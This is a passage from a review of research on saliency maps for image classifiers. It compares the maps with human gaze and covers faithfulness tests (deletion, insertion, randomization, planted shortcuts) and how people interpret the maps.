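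For 80% of the images, they found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. When they instead picked the brightest patches in a Grad-CAM map, ten were enough for only about half of the images. So the brightest parts of a saliency map are often not a sufficient set, even when a small one exists.

Some photographs have several sufficient sets in different places. Shitole and colleagues show three separate regions of a goldfinch photograph, each enough for a confident classification as "goldfinch", and point out that two ordinary saliency maps might not show that any of them is important. If that is common, saliency maps don't mark every relevant feature, at least not visibly.

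It is unclear how common this is, because their figures conflict. They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping sets per image, but their breakdown lists 79% of images with just one, which would put the average closer to 1.2. They report about five sets per image when two sets are allowed to share a patch.

Jiang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, the network in the eye-tracking study, on 5,000 ImageNet images. Their search found an average of 6.8 minimal sets per image, with an average of 7.3 patches in each. These sets may overlap, and a wider search would presumably find more. So ResNet-50 can often reach the same label from any of several sets of patches, each covering only about 15% of the image.

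Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when a set loses patches. In ResNet-50, an average of about 300 smaller combinations per image kept at least half of the original confidence, compared with about 7,300 in Swin-T, a vision transformer. They call networks like ResNet-50 more "disjunctive" because such networks need only a few patches and can use any of several combinations, a bit like the model for which either patch is enough. They call Swin-T more "compositional" because it builds its confidence from many patches and loses it gradually. Much of the difference came from how the network rescales its internal responses during training. When they replaced Swin-T's layer normalization with batch normalization, which ResNet-50 uses, the number of such combinations fell by about 80%.

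These are real differences in how networks combine evidence, but a single heatmap shows them poorly. RISE rarely tests a complete set of patches. If each patch has a 50% chance of being visible, a particular set of seven is complete in only one mask out of 128, or about 60 of the 8,000 masks that RISE typically uses. The rest of the map comes from the network's confidence when it sees incomplete sets.

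Shitole and colleagues proposed a different display, the structured attention graph. It shows up to three sufficient sets for an image and, below each one, how the model's confidence changes as patches are removed. They tested it on 60 students, who saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and chose the one they thought the model would label more confidently. With the graphs, students averaged 8.6 correct choices out of 10. They averaged 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with another heatmap method. Guessing would give 5. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the heatmaps didn't significantly change performance compared with no explanation.

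Another group saw the sufficient sets without the graph below them and scored significantly lower, so the advantage did not come only from seeing several sets. People apparently also needed to see what each patch contributed, information that rescaled RISE maps lose in the three-patch example.

Researchers could use the same search to test Qi and colleagues' conclusion directly. For each of the 160 photographs, they could find as many minimal sufficient sets as possible, combine them into one region, and measure how much of that region the saliency map marks, without using human gaze. They could then check separately whether explainers look at the same region.

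### Relevant features that mean nothing to people

A complete map of relevant features might not resemble human attention at all. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for sets of single pixels, instead of large patches, that were sufficient for a confident classification. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and those pixels often lay outside the object. They were concentrated on the outline of the plate and the table for a pizza, and they included bamboo for a giant panda and sky for a traffic light.

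Bamboo is at least an understandable clue to a panda, but many of the sets made no sense to anyone. Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and asked four people to name what they saw. The people were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on ordinary photographs was right about 95% of the time on these reduced images, almost exactly as often as on the full ones. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced images, so here too, showing the model more of the image can make it less sure.

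Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. A few pixels on a blank background look nothing like a photograph, so the network's confidence may be a meaningless reaction to a strange input. To address this, they trained new networks on only the remnants. These networks reached almost the same accuracy on remnants of new photographs, which suggests that the pixels carry real information about the categories.

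That answer isn't entirely convincing. The network that chose the pixels had seen the whole photograph, so the pattern of pixels it kept could itself reveal the label, and a new network could learn to read that pattern. The remnants were also fairly specific to the network that chose them. Another network with the same design, trained from a different starting point, labelled only 26% of them correctly. Still, the sets are sufficient for the network that chose them, which is all the definition of relevance requires.

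If ResNet-50 relies on such pixels, a map that marked every relevant feature would be bright on plates, sky and scattered dots, and look less like the gaze of someone explaining a pizza. Carter and colleagues say that a faithful method should produce these nonsensical results, and warn against methods that favour what people expect. High similarity to explainers' gaze could therefore mean either that the network uses sensible features in these photographs or that the map has missed the other features it uses. RISE could easily miss them because its masks hide large soft blocks and cannot isolate scattered pixels. Grad-CAM has the same problem because its resolution is low.

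Searches with 7 × 7 patches also miss scattered pixels, partly by design, because Jiang and colleagues chose large patches to keep the search from exploiting tiny changes to the image. Whether scattered pixels should count as features depends partly on the question being asked. They matter a great deal for predicting when the network will fail, but less for finding which part of an ordinary photograph it responds to.

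### Relevant to which question

Which features are relevant also depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. To illustrate this, they used the same ResNet-50 to make three different maps for one photograph of a sports car, answering "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?"

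A Grad-CAM map can change substantially when the question changes. Suppose the horse's head adds 5 to the score for "horse" and 5 to the score for "zebra", while its flank adds 3 to "horse" and takes 1 away from "zebra". A Grad-CAM map for "horse" is brightest on the head. To ask why the answer is "horse" and not "zebra", one can apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the two scores. The head then gets 0 and the flank gets 4, so the head is dark in the second map. Neither map is wrong, but neither marks everything relevant to both questions.

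This also complicates the comparison between XAI methods. Grad-CAM uses the raw score for one label, which other labels don't affect, while RISE uses the label's probability, which falls when a rival label's score rises. A patch that raises the scores for "horse" and "zebra" equally brightens the Grad-CAM map for "horse", but it may barely raise the probability of "horse" if "zebra" is the only serious rival. So "all relevant features" means something different for each method.

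Participants also chose among only 20 labels, whereas a standard ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000. On the participants' list, the nearest rival to a lemon was probably a tennis ball, but ImageNet's labels also include oranges. A glance at the shape may be enough to rule out a tennis ball, while ruling out an orange might require the colour or texture of the skin. The network may need more evidence than a person does simply because it has more labels to exclude. This could make its saliency maps broader than a person's gaze during naming, even if both weigh evidence in the same way.

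Explainers, who were writing as if for a young child, answered yet another question, closest to "What does a lemon look like?", which doesn't name an alternative. A fairer comparison would give people and the model the same question. Researchers could ask participants why an animal is a horse and not a zebra, record where they look, and compare their gaze with a saliency map for the difference between the model's horse and zebra scores. If saliency maps share something with human explanation beyond covering the object, changing the question should shift the gaze heatmap and the saliency map in the same direction.

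### Whether people's explanations describe their own decisions

The explanation task relied on participants knowing how they had classified each image, but Qi and colleagues describe image classification as often automatic and unconscious. If so, participants may have had little to report, and their written explanations would be accounts they put together afterwards of why the label fits.

Psychologists have argued about this since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their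 judgements, and instead answer "why" questions from general ideas about which reasons are plausible, as an outsider would.

Later replies narrowed this claim. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that people probably have access to their mental processes at least some of the time, and that the useful question is when. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking about while they work on a problem, but are less reliable when asked afterwards to give reasons, especially for things they never consciously attended to.

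By that standard, the explanation task is close to the worst case. People who recognise a horse at a glance have few conscious steps to remember, and they gave their explanations only after finishing the whole classification task. Someone who sees the photograph again can write about the mane and hooves without remembering the earlier trial. Consistent with this, how a person looked at images in one task did not significantly predict how they looked at them in the other.

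Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests an experiment in which a new group of people explains the same labels without having classified the images. If their gaze and texts were like those of the original participants, the original explanations probably drew on general knowledge about horses and on the photograph, and only a little on memories of naming it.

This weakens the argument where it relies on an analogy with people. Participants' explanations may be excellent guides to what is relevant to a label and still reveal little about how anyone reached it. A saliency map that resembles them would also be a good guide to what is relevant, but the resemblance gives no reason to think it shows how the model reached the label. The map does have one advantage over human explanations. A person explaining herself may rely on a theory about horses, but RISE and Grad-CAM calculate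 their maps from the model's own responses, so researchers can test the maps' accuracy on the model.

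## Resemblance to human attention and faithfulness to the model

Similarity to human attention measures a saliency map's plausibility, and only tests on the model can measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such tests should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell which features a model relied on wouldn't need an explanation. Labels and outlines supplied by people are also unsuitable, because they show what the model should have used, and an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

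They define a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's true reasoning process, which is a demanding standard. They point out that many tests rely on the assumption that two models reason alike whenever their predictions match. The two models that accept either of two patches are a counterexample, since only one of them always reads both. Altering images and recording outputs can show what a model's output depends on, but not the steps that led to it.

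Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### When a model relies on the background

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier trained on photographs in which every bird appears against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on these images could be accurate using only the background, only the animal, or both. Nobody can therefore tell from the photograph whether a saliency map that marks the bird is correct.

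Suppose a classifier recognises the horse in the nine-cell photograph only from the five cells of pasture around it. A faithful map is bright on those five cells and dark on the horse. Compared with the gaze of someone who looks equally at the four horse cells, it has a cosine similarity of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −1, the worst possible scores. A map that outlines the horse gets a perfect 1 on both, but anyone who believed it would wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a horse on a beach.

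A model can also use unexpected evidence without making a mistake. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of vision-language models, shows examples where the model answered correctly even though its saliency map correlated negatively with human attention. In one, the map highlighted the lines and surface of a sports court, while people had looked at the players.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that low similarity has at least three possible causes. The model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the saliency map may misrepresent what the model uses, or people may be wrong about which parts matter most.

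*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends comparing models' visual strategies with human attention, so that models rely less on spurious correlations and are accurate for the right reasons. The aim is sensible, but the comparison reveals a model's strategy only if there is separate evidence that the saliency map is faithful.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests of faithfulness that don't involve people. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those brightest in the saliency map, and records the probability of the label after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an image without the photograph's content and restores pixels in the same order, which should make the probability rise quickly if the map is faithful.

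Each test summarises its curve by the area underneath. With $n$ patches, let $I_{-k}$ be the photograph without the $k$ patches that are brightest in the map, and $I_{+k}$ an empty image that contains only those patches. If $f$ is the probability of the label, the scores are approximately

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(I_{-k}),\qquad \mathrm{Insertion}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(I_{+k})$$

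A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. For example, a photograph might have four patches, and a model might give "horse" a probability of 0.1 when all four are hidden. Revealing the pasture adds 0.6, revealing the head adds 0.2, and revealing the legs or sky adds nothing.

| Saliency map | Order of patches | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | pasture, head, legs, sky | 0.30 | 0.70 |
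| Human-like | head, legs, pasture, sky | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The faithful map wins both tests although it would look wrong to most people.

Researchers often compare a map with a random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports deletion scores of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order, and insertion scores of 0.888 and 0.605. The paper treats this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. The network probably does rely on the hand as a whole, but a random order is easy to beat when much of the picture is background. Comparing the map with an outline of the hand would be a harder test.

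The main weakness of both tests is that the altered images look nothing like the network's training images. A photograph with blacked-out patches may lower the network's confidence because the patches are unfamiliar, not because they removed useful information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining the network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. If the accuracy still drops, the missing pixels probably carried information.

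But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use something else. If the original network relied on the horse's head and the retrained one does just as well with the legs, a map that correctly marked the head fails the test. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection, and add that deletion without retraining gives wrong results for models for which either of two features is enough, like the two-patch models.

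Other researchers try to fill the holes more naturally. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting, which generates new image content to replace the missing pixels, and discards replacements that lead the classifier to an unrelated class. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six XAI methods depended on how the holes were filled. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that different tests can also disagree about which method is best, and attributes part of the inconsistency to this problem of unfamiliar images.

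The scores also depend on how coarse a map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested a method that divides the image into a grid and hides groups of cells. Finer grids improved the deletion score slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion score from 0.40 to 0.34. The paper suggests that RISE does so well at insertion because its masks are coarse. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a method's maps was enough to raise their score on the retraining test to about Grad-CAM's level.

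Recent methods optimise these scores directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the order of pixels that gives the best deletion and insertion curves. It tests the result with two ways of filling in the missing pixels, because the scores are so sensitive to the filling. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve to study what the score leaves out. With only a few pixels restored, the network may reach the same label as it did with the whole photograph, but through different internal computations. The tests can't detect this because they only record the output.

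### How faithful human attention is to a classifier

Liu and colleagues ran both tests on human attention maps, treating people's gaze as an explanation of the network. They deleted or inserted 1% of the image at each of 100 steps, filling deleted areas with random colours and inserting pixels into a black image. For ResNet-50 and Xception, human attention maps from both tasks were less faithful than the maps from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, although human maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the classification task.

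Liu and colleagues conclude that people and these networks use different features. This is expected, because Grad-CAM calculates its maps from the network, while the participants knew nothing about the network. Liu and colleagues explain the difference between tasks using Qi and colleagues' argument that explainers attend to all the relevant evidence.

The greater spread of gaze during explanation could produce the same difference, because a narrow map contains little information about what to remove after its bright spot is gone. A wide map doesn't score better just because it is bright in more places, since deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels and remove the same area from every image.

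In the nine-cell photograph, suppose each of the four horse cells adds 0.2 to a starting probability of 0.1. If an explainer looked at all four, her map ranks them ahead of the other five. Someone who named the horse at a glance looked only at the head, so her map ranks that cell first and leaves the other eight in no particular order.

| Human attention map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
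| Explaining: all four horse cells | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Naming: the head, then a random order | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The explainer's map is more faithful by both tests, even though the one cell marked in the naming map is as important as any other. An outline of the horse would score as well as the explainer's map, though it involves no explanation. Real naming maps would probably score closer to the explainer's map than this one does, because they combine many people's first looks and their blur fades outwards, so the pixels near the head rank next.

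In Liu and colleagues' results, explanation gaze could be more faithful either because people who explain pick out more useful places or because they cover more of the object. Researchers could distinguish these accounts by comparing the first few steps of the curves, where both maps are still based on fixations. If explanation gaze is more faithful even for the first 5% of pixels, people who explain have picked out more useful places. If the curves separate only later, the advantage comes from covering more of the object. Testing an object mask in the same way would show how much of the advantage requires only knowing where the object is.

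### Tuning saliency maps to match human gaze

If human-like maps were generally more faithful, making a saliency map more human-like should also make it more faithful. Liu and colleagues tested this with the modified Grad-CAM they trained to imitate human gaze. Training left the network unchanged and adjusted only eight numbers, which control how much the method blurs the gradients and the finished map, and how much weight it gives to positive and negative values.

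For the two classifiers, tuning raised plausibility in most cases but slightly lowered faithfulness, except that Xception's insertion score improved. Any gain in resemblance therefore came from changing how the maps describe the network, not from changing the network's decisions.

One possible reason is that the tuned method used negative gradients, which Liu and colleagues found helpful for matching human gaze. People may well look at parts of an image that count against the label, but deleting such a part can raise the network's confidence, which worsens the map's deletion score.

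The results were different for object detectors. 49 people searched one set of 160 driving scenes for vehicles, and 27 searched another set. Their attention maps usually had better insertion scores than the existing saliency maps for the two detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, and also had better deletion scores for YOLO-v5s. Tuning improved both plausibility and faithfulness, except for Faster R-CNN's deletion score, which Liu and colleagues consider unreliable because that detector's maps are so fragmented.

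They suggest that people and detectors use similar information to find vehicles, and that existing XAI methods describe the detectors badly. Without further tuning, the adjusted method also beat ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 images of everyday objects, though not by much. Its insertion score was 0.133 against 0.109, and its deletion score 0.756 against 0.741. (They score deletion by how far confidence falls, so higher is better for both.)

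But a map could also do well in the detector experiment by being brightest on the vehicles. A detector's confidence in a car presumably depends mostly on the car's own pixels, and the tests stopped once they had altered an area equal to the total area of the detected boxes. People searching for vehicles look at vehicles, whereas ordinary Grad-CAM often marked unrelated areas. The result shows that people looked at the right objects, but not that people and detectors used the same features within them.

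Blurring accounts for most of the improvement in insertion. For YOLO-v5s, blurring alone raised the score from 0.010 to 0.081, compared with 0.084 for the fully tuned method. For Faster R-CNN, blurring alone scored slightly higher than full tuning (0.132 against 0.129) but worsened the deletion score. The maps became smoother and more human-like at the same time, so the joint improvement doesn't show that resemblance caused the higher faithfulness.

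Liu and colleagues also checked whether images with more human-like maps had more faithful maps. For insertion, the correlation was .09 for Faster R-CNN and .18 for YOLO-v5s, so similarity to human attention accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in faithfulness. For deletion, both correlations were slightly negative and not significant.

Even the small insertion correlations may be less certain than they seem. Their p-values imply more than 600 data points, but there were only 320 images. Each image apparently counts twice, once for each of two closely related XAI methods. Liu and colleagues report no such correlations for the classifiers. On this evidence, someone looking at a single image can't infer from a human-like map that the map is faithful.

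### People and a network classify the same fragments

Müller and colleagues tested what people and a network could recognise from the maps, rather than comparing the maps themselves. They blacked out all but the most important 5% of each of the 60 scenes from the earlier comparison of gaze, pointing and drawing. That 5% was selected using people's gaze-pointing, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI, an XAI method that scores whole regions of similar pixels.

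In each trial, participants saw a label such as "desert" and then a fragment, and decided whether they matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, wrong labels could come from any category, so participants could easily reject "desert" for a piece of an office. The second experiment, with 24 new people, used only the most similar wrong label, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The researchers then gave the same fragments to ResNet-152, the network whose decisions Grad-CAM and XRAI were used to explain.

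The table shows people's errors in the second experiment and how often the network had the correct label among its five best guesses.

| Source of the fragment | People's errors: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | Network correct: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze-pointing | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
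| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the fragments from XAI methods. Both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills, and worse with XRAI on landscapes. But the agreement is based on few images. Of the 20 scenes of each type, the network recognised ten lighthouses or windmills (50%) with XRAI and six (30%) with Grad-CAM. It recognised no landscapes with XRAI and three with Grad-CAM. It recognised no indoor scene from any fragment of this size.

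People and the network performed differently on the fragments that people had selected. For lighthouses and windmills, participants had an error rate of about 4% with both gaze and drawings, but the network recognised 16 of the 20 from drawings and only seven from gaze. The two kinds of fragment show similar content, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the format caused the difference. Drawings give one connected region, while gaze gives scattered blobs with sharp edges and black gaps between them. People can ignore the gaps, but the network had not been trained on such images. The insertion test has the same weakness, which could also make human gaze look less faithful to the model than it is.

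For these objects, the network did better with the drawings than with the fragments from its own saliency maps, so a region that makes sense to people can be more useful to the network than the region an XAI method marks as most important. But the network may still have relied on a different region when it saw the whole scene, even if the one that makes sense to people was sufficient.

Larger fragments helped the network with indoor scenes, where XRAI gave the best results once about a quarter of the image was visible. XRAI's small fragments had been the hardest for people, but people saw only small fragments, so it is unclear how much they and the network would have differed at the same size. People also had an easier task, because they only judged whether one label fitted, while the network chose among 365.

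### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Another way to test a saliency map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong labels. An XAI method whose maps barely change in these tests can't be describing what the network learned.

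Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the tests because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels and drops negative gradients on the way, produced maps that hardly changed, whether it was used alone or combined with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks contours without any model. An edge map of a horse would probably overlap with an explainer's gaze, since most of the edges may lie on the horse, but it would contain no information about why a network answered "horse".

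*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) replies that researchers shouldn't use this test to rank methods. A method that produces random noise would pass easily, because two noisy maps never look alike. The paper proves this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, whose expected magnitude is lowest when two maps don't vary together, provided their average brightness is fixed and they don't vary in opposite directions.

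They also argue that some maps should stay similar after layers are randomised. If the early layers of a network don't respond to a smooth lake, changing the later layers can't make the lake affect the output. In ResNets, connections that skip over layers carry much of the signal past any single randomised layer. Binder and colleagues found that after they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for its 1,000 labels still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map of the randomised network should therefore look much the same as the original map.

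In their own test, which blurred parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation was clearly more faithful than plain gradients, although it does worse on randomisation tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of randomisation tests also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. A map that persists after the model is completely randomised is still suspect, but passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful.

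Qi and colleagues' comparison could use the same idea. If maps from a ResNet-50 with random weights also resembled human attention during explanation more than during classification, the task effect wouldn't depend on anything the network had learned. Randomising every layer would be best, since ResNet-50 also has skip connections.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of saliency maps for mammograms, already combines several such controls. It includes networks with random weights and a map that marks small conspicuous spots without using a classifier. It also tests the classifier's reliance on a lesion directly by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in the score with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. Comparing the effect of filling in the horse with that of filling in equally large parts of the pasture would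 similarly show how much a network relies on the horse, whatever its saliency map looks like.

### Planted shortcuts

In the most direct tests, researchers control which evidence a model can use. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled photographs of two similar bird species, so that the birds no longer predicted the labels. They then altered part of every image that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network can label new images of this kind correctly only by relying on the alteration.

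About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of a map's total brightness that fell inside the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the map. A faithful map should score close to 1, but none of five XAI methods, including Grad-CAM, consistently produced maps that did. The best method, SHAP, put 69% of its brightness in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. The measure penalizes coarse methods, since a Grad-CAM map of a small watermark inevitably spills over the watermark's edges. But coarseness can't easily explain why, for most methods and alterations, the share of brightness in the region didn't clearly rise as the networks learned to rely on the alteration.

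Later tests have given mixed results. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted markers in handwritten digits and in medical images with text, then measured how well the region each method picked out overlapped with the marker, where 1 is a perfect match. Its own method, which looks for edits that change the prediction, scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the medical images with text. The best ordinary method for marking parts of the input scored 0.56 and 0.15.

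*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) had more success with a watermark on photographs of zebras. The networks had to tell zebras from horses, and the researchers varied the share of training images that carried the watermark. At 25%, the watermark's average rank across many saliency maps was already between second and third in importance among 12 kinds of image region. The maps therefore revealed the shortcut while its effect on accuracy was still only 3.6%. The same maps would have scored lower on resemblance to human attention because they highlighted the watermark.

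Saliency maps can't show some shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show the reason for these mistakes, because it can only mark what is in the photograph and the patch was missing. The map could look sensible and still leave out the main cause of the error.

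Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether training a network to produce more human-like maps makes it rely on the object. This goes further than Liu and colleagues' tuning, which did not change the network. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts that often predicted the label: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image.

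Some networks were penalized during training when their saliency maps were bright outside the object or didn't match its outline. This raised the share of brightness on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images that showed only the object improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, although it made the maps only modestly more plausible.

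The clearest case was a ResNet-18 trained on images in which a coloured square predicted the label 95% of the time. Its original maps could be faithful because they marked the square. After training with all the methods combined, the network relied more on the clothing and its maps looked much better, but their faithfulness fell for every XAI method tested. Dembinsky and colleagues explain that the training shifted the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network's reliance on it.

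*CAMAL* (2026) reports the opposite result. Training a model's attention to follow object outlines made the attention match the outlines more closely and score as more faithful in deletion and insertion tests. The two results are compatible if the training in *CAMAL* made the model depend more on the object. Dembinsky and colleagues checked for such dependence in their own networks by showing them the object without the shortcut and the shortcut without the object. This test requires neither a saliency map nor data on human attention.

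## What people conclude from a map that looks human

A saliency map's resemblance to human attention can change what people believe about the model, even if it reveals little about the model itself. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people who know nothing specific about an AI system assume it will classify an image as they would, which the paper calls "belief projection". When people then see a saliency map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and become more confident that the AI chose the label whose imagined map is most similar.

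### How a human-like map confirms what people already assume

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) give the example of an image of a barn with a weathervane, which ResNet-50 labelled "flagpole". Most people would expect the AI to answer "barn", but a saliency map that is brighter on the weathervane than on the building gives them a reason to doubt that.

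The 2022 theory turns this into a calculation. Let $P(c)$ be how probable a viewer thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI answered $c$. Let $s_c$ be the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the map she would have drawn for $c$. With two possible labels, $c$ and $c'$, her odds after seeing the map $e$ are

$$\frac{P(c\mid e)}{P(c'\mid e)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}\,\exp\big(\lambda\,(s_c-s_{c'})\big)$$

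where $\lambda$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects her.

Suppose she is 80% sure of "barn" and $\lambda$ is 4. If the map is bright on the weathervane, its similarity might be 0.4 to her drawing for "barn" and 0.8 to her drawing for "flagpole". Her confidence in "barn" then falls to 45%. If the map outlines the barn instead and the two similarities swap, her confidence rises to 95%, even though the AI answered "flagpole".

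So a human-like map doesn't correct the mistaken assumption, and in this example strengthens it. The formula doesn't account for whether the map is faithful, so a map that misrepresents the model persuades her exactly as much as an accurate one with the same similarities.

This also gives the task effect some practical importance. According to the theory, viewers compare a saliency map with the explanation they would give, rather than with their first glance at the image. If saliency maps resemble people's attention during explanation, the maps probably look much as viewers expect, at least when people draw the same regions they look at.

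### How well the theory fits

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given. One label was correct, and the other was the AI's mistake or, if the AI was right, a category it often confused with the correct one. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, while another group of 46 also saw saliency maps, made with a method that is mathematically equivalent to RISE. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions important for the correct or the incorrect label. The researchers averaged these outlines to represent the maps that viewers would have drawn.

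Without saliency maps, participants predicted that the AI would choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. With the maps, they were about 14 percentage points better at predicting the AI's mistakes and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct answers.

For each photograph, the researchers compared the share of participants who guessed the AI's answer with the share the theory predicts. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was .86. That is a close fit, but the theory's predictions use $P(c)$, which comes from people who saw the same photographs without maps. Those people's answers alone already predict high scores where the AI was right and low scores where it was wrong. The researchers also did not preregister this correlation as a test.

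A preregistered test is more informative about the maps themselves. The full theory predicted responses to photographs that weren't used to fit it better than the answers from the group without maps did ($p = .006$), and better than a version that compared maps by raw pixel differences ($p = .02$). Comparing the saliency map with human drawings therefore improves the predictions, though the .86 figure doesn't show by how much.

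The two drawing groups also had different instructions. People drawing for the correct label had to enclose the object, while those drawing for the incorrect label had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. The expected map for the correct label was therefore close to an object mask, so any saliency map that covers the whole object should push viewers towards the correct label.

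On 33 of the 89 photographs, the saliency map made people worse at predicting the AI's answer. Under the theory, this could happen because a strange-looking map makes people doubt a correct answer or because a sensible-looking one leads them to miss a mistake. The theory therefore implies that human-like maps can be dangerous, but this still needs its own test, because the experiment didn't vary how human the maps looked while keeping everything else the same.

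### Whether saliency maps help people predict a model

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict what a model will do. In the 2021 experiment, 66 people saw saliency maps together with example images from both categories, and 76 people saw neither. With these explanations, people predicted more of the AI's errors (44% rather than 33%) but fewer of its correct answers (79% rather than 85%).

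Overall success rose from 50% to 55%, but the AI was wrong on two thirds of the images. If the same rates held for a more accurate AI, the explanations would lower overall success when the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. The explanations might still be worthwhile where missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

Müller found similarly mixed results in her review. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared showing people saliency maps with showing them no explanation. Among these, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% a harm, with some studies reporting more than one of these. The task made a large difference. Saliency maps helped most when people had to judge the AI, for example by detecting a bias, and these benefits came mainly when the AI was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps seldom helped, and the few benefits came mainly when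 the AI was right.

Even for judging the AI, the maps helped only with some kinds of mistake. They didn't help people predict when an AI would confuse two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same whichever species the AI chose. Müller concludes that saliency maps are generally useful when knowing which parts of the image the AI relied on is enough to work out what went wrong.

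The XAI method mattered less than expected. Many studies reported differences between methods, but some of them compared saliency maps with other kinds of explanation. The differences were clearest when people had to recognise an image from fragments a method had selected, which isn't how people normally use saliency maps. Studies that deliberately distorted the maps, or made them highlight regions people consider irrelevant, usually found little effect on performance.

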